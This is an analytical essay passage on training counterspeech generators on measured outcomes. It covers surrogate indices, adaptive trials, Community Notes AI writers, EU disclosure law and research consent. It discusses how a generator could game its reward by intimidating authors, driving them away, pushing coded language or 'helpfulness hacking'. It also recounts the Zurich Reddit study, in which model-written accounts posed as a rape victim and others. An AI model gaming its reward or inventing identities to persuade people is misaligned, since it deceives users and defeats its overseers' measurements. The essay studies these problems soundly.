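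Meta's advert generator is an example of the full cycle, from measuring clicks to training on a reward and testing the result. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes how the team collected past adverts that differed only in their text and marked the version with more clicks per view as better. It also reports that a reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict click rates directly. The reward included a penalty for length because the generator tended to write adverts that were too long. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those given the model trained on this reward got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained by imitation (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, p = 0.03).

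Meta's delivery system may have shown different versions of an advert to different people, so some of the differences in the training data could come from the audience. The final trial avoids that problem because Meta randomised the advertisers. But it still measured clicks instead of purchases, the real goal, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. A counterspeech developer who rewards deletion because fear and violence are hard to measure would make a similar compromise.

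The other difference is that thousands of people see the same advert, so each text's click rate can be measured, while a tailored reply goes to one author once. Starting with a few dozen stock replies and sending each to many people would be easier, especially since tailored replies did no better than stock warnings on X.

The reward model also has to compare replies that answer similar posts. Han and colleagues found that the hearts users gave Meta's chatbot clustered in subjects such as recommendations and personal writing, so a high score partly reflects the subject. Deletions probably cluster too, since people may delete a careless joke more readily than a statement of belief.

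### When an early result can replace a later one

A developer who wants to know how counterspeech affects people over six months can't wait that long after every round of training. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice gave a criterion for when an early measurement can be used instead. Once we know the early measurement, also knowing whether somebody received the treatment must not improve our prediction of the later outcome. Suppose two otherwise similar men each wrote three hateful posts in the first week, but only one of them got a reply. If first-week posts satisfy Prentice's criterion, we should expect both men to write the same number of hateful posts over the next six months.

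In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome. They learn the prediction from a separate dataset that contains the early and later outcomes but need not record who was treated. In the simplest case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in the prediction, then add the results. Say a reply lowers first-week hateful posts by 0.2 and raises the chance of deletion by 2 percentage points. If each first-week post predicts six more over six months and a deletion predicts five fewer, the estimated effect is −0.2 × 6 − 0.02 × 5 = −1.3, or 1.3 fewer hateful posts over six months.

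Besides Prentice's criterion, the method requires that treatment was as good as random in the experiment and that early and later outcomes are related in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California. Their estimate from six quarters of data on work, earnings and benefits was close to the programme's measured effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Matching that precision by enlarging the experiment would take about 2.4 times as many participants. But early employment is an early version of the outcome they wanted to predict, so the two are much more closely linked than deleting a post and giving up hate.

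#### How a surrogate gets the sign wrong

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) identifies two ways Prentice's criterion can fail. An unrecorded factor may influence both the early and the later outcome, or the treatment may affect the later outcome by a route that bypasses the early one.

Both could happen at once in counterspeech. Suppose people who delete their posts write four fewer hateful posts over the next six months than people who don't, but only because they are more easily embarrassed, and deleting has no effect of its own. A nagging reply raises deletion by 5 percentage points, so the index predicts 0.2 fewer hateful posts per author. But the nagging also annoys people into writing 0.3 more on average. The reward would be positive for a reply that increases hateful posting, which statisticians call the surrogate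 paradox.

Technology companies have more experience with this problem than anyone studying hate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects seldom change sign over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that the benefit of running more tests, faster, probably outweighs the loss of reliability.

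The exceptions are worrying for counterspeech because several involve the quality of what people see. When Facebook turned off some of the ranking rules that held back low-quality posts, users were more active after one month but less active after two years. When it sent fewer and more relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Effects can also shrink without reversing. A Pinterest feature raised daily use by 7% soon after launch but by only 2.5% later.

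Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from experiments rather than from ordinary records, but this requires at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index. Few trials of replies have followed authors for longer than a month, so a counterspeech developer would have to use something simpler, such as the number of hateful posts in the first week as a stand-in for the number over six months. The workshop's participants found that an early measurement of the same outcome is often hard to improve on as a surrogate.

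Chance can also make a poor surrogate look good. If one group happens to contain more prolific posters, it will have more hateful posts in both the first week and the sixth month, so the two estimated effects will be correlated even if the reply did nothing. To remove this problem, the developer can randomly split each experiment's participants into two halves, measure the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other, and check whether the two effects still agree across experiments.

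### Choosing which replies to test

An adaptive experiment can need fewer authors because it assigns more of them to promising replies while the trial is running. It might start by sending ten replies equally often, then send the better ones more often after each batch of results. Early rankings are unreliable, though. With 1,000 authors per reply, a reply that raises the deletion rate by one percentage point more than another will look better only about 80% of the time. The trial should therefore keep sending some people the replies that look worse, and keep a group that gets no reply.

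The inverse-probability estimator uses the changing probabilities. If the chance of sending a reply falls to 1%, each author who gets it counts 100 times, so one unusual person can dominate the result. A minimum chance of 5% would cap the weight at 20. Slow outcomes also limit the savings, because a trial that waits four weeks for each batch's results can adapt only about once a month.

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey used an adaptive design on Facebook Messenger to find ways of discouraging people in Kenya and Nigeria from sharing false claims about Covid-19. In the first stage, they assigned more people to the messages that had worked best for similar users. In the second, they tested the leading messages on new people, which matters because the message that scores best in a noisy test usually owes part of its score to chance. However, their outcome was what participants said they would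 share, which researchers can collect within minutes, whereas counting someone's hateful posts over a month takes a month.

#### Simulated readers as a filter

Language models could also screen drafts before any real author sees them. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) combines a language model's predictions with adaptive testing, using data from 17,681 headline tests. For counterspeech, simulated readers might score 40 drafts, and the 20 with the highest scores would go to the trial. If the scores correlated at 0.3 with the drafts' true effects, those 20 would on average be better than the full set by 0.24 standard deviations of those effects.

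Simulated people tend to respond more strongly than real people do. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* found this by comparing simulated responses with the results of 67 past marketing tests. Adjusting the simulation to data from before each test, and showing the same simulated person both versions, made the predicted effect sizes much more accurate. A filter only has to rank drafts correctly, so exaggerated responses do little harm if the exaggeration affects all drafts equally.

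The correlation could also be negative, and the filter would then throw out the best drafts without anyone noticing. The developer can check for this by including a few randomly chosen rejected drafts in every trial. If they do as well as the selected ones, the filter is useless. Simulation is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but the evidence on simulated audiences is too weak to justify using simulation as the source of the reward.

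### Community Notes ratings as a reward

X already trains a text generator on judgements from its own users. Community Notes lets volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring formula:

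rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_rater is how generous a particular rater is. The two f terms describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the system infers from past ratings. What remains, i_note, is the note's helpfulness score. If every right-leaning rater approves of a note and every left-leaning rater rejects it, the viewpoint terms explain the pattern and i_note stays low. If both sides mostly approve, viewpoint explains nothing and i_note rises.

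Li and colleagues proposed using this score as a reward. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note, then calculate the note's score from those predictions. They warned that a generator might learn to write persuasive but false notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle into one bland, inoffensive style.

#### Results so far

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI note writer that X had working by June 2026. It uses an ordinary Grok model and a second one trained further on Community Notes data. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. On 42% of the posts with a public note, no human had proposed one. Since AI writers joined in September 2025, the number of notes shown each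 day has risen by 86%.

These results reflect much more than training on ratings. One model selects posts likely to earn a successful note, and lets through only 17% of the largest feed. Others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes whose early ratings are poor, sometimes after three ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, say their comparison of writing techniques is limited. We therefore can't tell from the share of notes shown how much the training improved the writing.

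The choice of posts may also help explain why two other evaluations seem to disagree. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers 31,464 AI-written notes from the first seven months and finds that X showed 18% of them, more than double the rate for human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes.

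The AI was at a disadvantage because it could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post. Its notes usually appeared later than human notes and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51), and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). A generator rewarded with the raw score would be penalised for being late, regardless of what it wrote. A counterspeech trial should therefore randomise who gets a reply, and either keep the delay the same across versions or randomise it too.

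Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 100, the advantage was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters.

Raters can also improve a note after it appears. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which volunteers rate an AI-written note and suggest changes, and the system then writes a new version. These suggestions give the model more information than a score does, but they still reflect what raters want.

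#### Why helpful is not the same as effective

A helpfulness rating records what a volunteer thinks of a note. It doesn't compare outcomes with and without the note, and the volunteer is usually neither the post's author nor someone the post attacks. Cross-partisan approval is a stricter test than approval from a few crowdworkers, but both measure opinions about the text.

Notes that appear publicly do seem to have effects. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and increased the odds of deletion by 103%. If counterspeech increased the odds of deletion as much, the deletion rate on X would rise from the control group's 7.1% to 13.5%, and a trial could detect this with about 360 authors per group. But X attaches notes to the post itself, which gives them more prominence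 and authority than a stranger's reply, and it doesn't assign them at random.

Those studies compare posts with notes to posts without them, so they can't show whether a higher-rated note works better than a lower-rated one. X could test this on posts with two approved notes by showing one of the two at random and counting reposts and deletions. The results would show how well the helpfulness score predicts a note's effect, which a developer needs to know before training on that score.

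The formula would also have a problem with hate speech, because a reply defending refugees would need approval from people who dislike them. The safest way to score well might be to say little about refugees. The nurse might rate "Let's all stay respectful" as useless while both political sides approve of it, and if she is one of a few refugees among hundreds of raters, her opinion hardly affects the score.

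### Ways to game a measured outcome

A generator can also exploit an outcome that researchers measure directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that learns people active on day 7 tend to stay, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people are active on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts who stays. The table lists the most likely ways for a counterspeech generator to reduce the number of hateful posts without reducing hate.

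| What the replies might do | Why the count improves | Measurement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidate authors | Frightened people post less | Ask authors whether they felt threatened; count their ordinary posts on the same subject | Block threats and personal details before sending |
| Drive authors to other accounts or sites | Their hate disappears from the data | Count departures in every group; follow a panel of users across sites | Assume that missing authors kept posting at their old rate |
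| Push authors towards coded language | The classifier misses it | Have people read a random sample of later posts | Correct each group's count for the hate its classifier missed |
| Make people post less of everything | Hateful posts fall with the rest | Count other posts as well | Reject a model if harmless posting falls by more than a set amount |

A strict rule against threats could remove replies that work, because it would forbid the generic warnings that did best on X. Penalties during training did not eliminate forbidden strategies in the experiments by Wei's team, so a filter on every outgoing reply would be safer than a penalty alone. The developer also has to decide whether a warning about somebody's employer is information or a threat, and should do so before seeing which replies score best.

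Departures can distort the results even if few people leave. Bär and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in how many authors went missing. But suppose a reply drives away 2% of authors, each of whom would have written 50 hateful posts in the two weeks. Leaving them out of the analysis would lower the average number of hateful posts from 9.07 to about 8.2, although nobody had become less hateful. That drop equals most of the effect that Bär and colleagues measured for generic warnings. Hostile replies may have kept some newcomers from returning to hate communities on Reddit, so a generator could plausibly learn to drive people out.

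Coded language could produce an apparent effect similar in size to the drop after generic warnings, which was about 11%. If authors in both groups write ten hateful posts each, the classifier might find eight in the control group but only seven in the group that got replies, because those authors switched to euphemisms. Hate would then seem to have fallen by 12.5%. Human readers would have to check samples from both groups, because checking only the control group would miss the switch. They would also have to do this without knowing which authors had received a reply.

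In the Nigerian trial, total posting fell along with hateful posting, so a count of hateful posts alone can't show whether authors were persuaded or just discouraged from posting. Rewarding a lower share of hateful posts would create a different problem, because an author with 5 hateful posts out of 100 could halve the share by writing 100 harmless ones. The trial on X had a less obvious version of this problem. It counted hateful posts only among each author's latest 100, so anyone who wrote more than that could lower the count by adding harmless posts.

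Generators may also overuse a phrase until it becomes less effective. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a model whose use of "shocking" rose from 0.7% of headlines to 43.7% after it was fine-tuned on the results of headline tests. The word may well have attracted clicks when it was rare, but the old tests provide no evidence of how readers respond when it appears in nearly half of headlines. A warning about employers could lose its effect in the same way. The fresh trial should therefore send replies as often as the finished system would, and follow people who receive several.

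Measuring at a random date would keep a generator from learning to suppress hate just until the follow-up ends. The developer should also keep at least one outcome out of the reward, such as human readers' scores for a random sample of later posts. If the rewarded outcome improves in a new trial but the scores don't, the generator has probably found a loophole that isn't in the table.

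## Consent, disclosure and data access in live experiments

A reward based on measured effects requires replying to thousands of real people who post hate speech, and most developers of counterspeech generators have never posted a reply to one. Hong and colleagues, for example, considered such testing difficult and arguably unethical. Both objections are reasonable. A trial needs accounts that the platform won't ban, an ethics committee's approval, and access to what the recipients post for weeks afterwards. The recipients haven't agreed to take part, and asking them first would reveal that somebody is watching how they react.

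Refusing to run trials doesn't protect these people if somebody deploys the generator anyway. The man in the housing thread would still get a machine-written reply, but without a control group, nobody could tell whether such replies make things worse. So the case for trials is strong, if researchers can run them without wronging the people they study.

### Neutral accounts and a debrief

Bär and colleagues' trial of generic and tailored replies on X is one of the more careful examples. An ethics board at LMU Munich approved it. The researchers set up accounts at least three months in advance, with unisex English names and no stated gender, ethnicity, nationality or beliefs. To make the accounts look natural, they reposted content from organisations such as NASA and wrote posts like "Just witnessed the most breathtaking sunset!"

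The researchers checked by hand that each post was hateful and that each reply had a suitable tone. Software could have done the first check, but the ethics board's requirements led them to do it themselves. Manual checks like these make it harder to run a trial large enough to detect small effects.

Bär and colleagues argue that users consent to public replies when they accept X's terms of service. That acceptance covers getting a reply from a stranger, but it is a much weaker basis for assigning people to experimental groups and scoring their earlier and later posts. Facebook faced a similar question over a study that became public in 2014, in which it altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to influence their emotions. Its defenders said its data policy allowed this, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*.

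After the trial on X, the researchers told users about its goals and methods and let them withdraw their data. Only 15 of 2,778 did, which may mean that few people objected or that few read the message. A debrief has to wait until the last measurement, so a trial that follows authors for six months would leave them uninformed for that long.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used accounts run by language models to join these debates.

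According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model judge ranked them in a tournament, and the winner went online after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Some were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their past posts. Others came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The prompt for profiling users, which 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

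The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. Of these, 43% included a first-person claim to an identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The archive contains only comments that won their tournaments, so it can't show whether the judge favoured invented identities. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had reviewed every comment for harm before posting it, yet they still posted these claims. Developers who rely on human review need to tell reviewers to reject false claims about the writer as well as abuse.

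#### Objections and responses

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The moderators objected that the researchers had broken a rule against undisclosed AI content, manipulated members and never asked permission, which the moderators would have refused. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication, arguing that publishing the study would encourage more experiments without consent.

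Other critics pointed to damage to the community. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A debrief can't fully restore that trust, because the loss also affects people who never received a comment.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

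The university first responded, as quoted by the moderators, that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. The lead researcher nevertheless received a formal warning. A spokesperson later told 404 Media that the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. The committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The committee now plans stricter reviews and will coordinate with online communities before experiments.

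The researchers at first defended the experiment by arguing that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware that anyone is trying to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They also said that the ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. They later apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

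#### What has to stay hidden

Both teams concealed that a machine had written some or all of the replies and that the replies were part of an experiment. The Zurich team's defence has some force for a study of covert propaganda, because propagandists don't label their bots, but it is much weaker for counterspeech. A developer who plans to label replies needs to know how well labelled replies work, and a study that hides the machine's role would not measure that.

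Concealing the experiment is easier to justify, since people may behave better if they know researchers are counting their hateful posts. But concealment doesn't require an invented life story. The accounts on X posed as ordinary users, which was still deceptive, but they didn't claim personal suffering to win an argument.

### The duty to disclose in the EU

European law now requires disclosure in many cases. The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus had postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says it left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. The only transparency duty it delayed, for a short time, was the requirement that generators put machine-readable marks in their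 output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the law as requiring that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, even in a single exchange that they didn't start. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. On this interpretation, a bot that answered the man in the housing thread would probably have to identify itself. The duty wouldn't apply if a person had properly reviewed the reply and sent it as the one actually corresponding with the man.

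A second duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, which could include a reply about who gets social housing. Such text needs a label unless somebody has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find. Human review could therefore exempt an anonymous account from the first duty but not the second.

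Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt, and so is their output. That exemption ends when somebody puts the system to another use. A separate exemption covers product testing before release, but not in real-world conditions, so a company probably couldn't rely on it to test a generator on live threads.

These rules could lead a developer to train on the wrong data. A university could lawfully learn a reward from unlabelled replies, and a company could then use it to train a generator whose replies must be labelled as AI-written. If the label changes how people react, the reward will favour replies that work only when readers think a person wrote them.

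### What labels do to persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that a label saying only that a machine wrote the text has little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might have removed none of the effect or up to about 18% of it.

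In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) tested disclosure labels by having 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label based on the EU's design, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

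Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 when participants also saw the instructions. The label added little information, because at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to a machine. Seeing the instructions made participants argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative and judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. A charity would have to consider this harsher judgment before deploying a bot under its own name.

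Neither experiment establishes how a label would affect counterspeech. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't cover labels in social media feeds, where people may not know who wrote a post. The study by Gallegos and colleagues is closer to that situation, since only 31% of people who saw no label thought the message was machine-written. But the researchers chose policies on which few people held strong views, and their label, "expert AI model", is more flattering than "bot".

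The messages in both experiments also relied on evidence, whereas much counterspeech relies on social pressure or support. A warning that the neighbours will disapprove may be less persuasive if readers know no neighbour wrote it. Disclosing the purpose might matter less than it did for the chatbot, because the purpose of a reply objecting to a hateful post is already fairly clear.

A developer could measure the label's effect by randomising it, but that would take a large trial. Suppose an unlabelled reply raises the deletion rate from 7.13% to 9.13%, and a label halves that increase. Detecting the label's effect would take about 12,400 authors in each group, compared with 2,900 to detect the effect of the unlabelled reply. If the finished system will label its replies, the trial can be smaller if it labels every reply and compares labelled replies with no reply.

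### Access to later posts

A trial also depends on the platform for its data. Bär and colleagues used X's API, the interface through which programs request data, to find hateful posts and collect what the same users wrote later. They used another part of the API to distinguish posts that users had deleted from posts that had disappeared because X suspended the account or the user made it private. X ended free API access for researchers in 2023, so a team running such a trial now has to pay for access as well as get X's permission.

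Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to publicly visible and internal data from very large platforms, including X and Facebook. Access to internal data opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. For internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The request must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures that platforms take against them.

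The rules list individual users' exposure to content and the results of platforms' own A/B tests among the data that researchers can request. Exposure records would be valuable for studying counterspeech because they could show who saw a hateful post and whether they also saw the reply. A company that wants to train a commercial generator probably couldn't get these records, but it could use whatever the researchers publish.

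A legal right to data doesn't guarantee access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, but not to post replies or have a platform randomise them.

### Designs that need less deception

Researchers who use adverts, as in the Nigerian celebrity campaign, don't have to pose as a made-up neighbour, because users can see that somebody paid for the message. But adverts can't replace a trial of replies to particular posts.

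Researchers can also recruit people who agree to take part in a study without knowing exactly what it will test. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' dialogue experiments gave informed consent but weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) debriefed participants afterwards. Members of a counterspeech panel could similarly agree to share their posts and see occasional test messages over several months, then get a full explanation at the end.

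Few people who post hate are likely to join a panel, so panels would be better for studying bystanders and targets. A browser extension could show a reply to half of the panel members and hide it from the rest, without changing the thread for anyone else. Researchers could then ask the nurse how she felt, which they can't do in a trial based only on public posts. They would need to warn her that the study involves hateful material and let her leave at any time.

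Platforms could run the largest trials, since they can randomise replies and already hold the records of who saw them. They could also announce that they are testing automated replies without saying when or on whom. The Facebook study shows that a platform's permission does not replace its users' consent, so an outside ethics committee should still review the trial. The platform should also agree beforehand to publish the results, whatever they are.

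Moderators can give permission for a community, but not for each member. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and Foote and colleagues ran their chatbot study with moderators' help. For a trial of public replies, moderators could post a notice that a labelled bot will answer some hateful comments, then let researchers randomise the threads. Everyone would see the same notice, so the comparison between threads would still be fair. The results might not apply to communities whose moderators refuse, which probably include those where hate is the norm.
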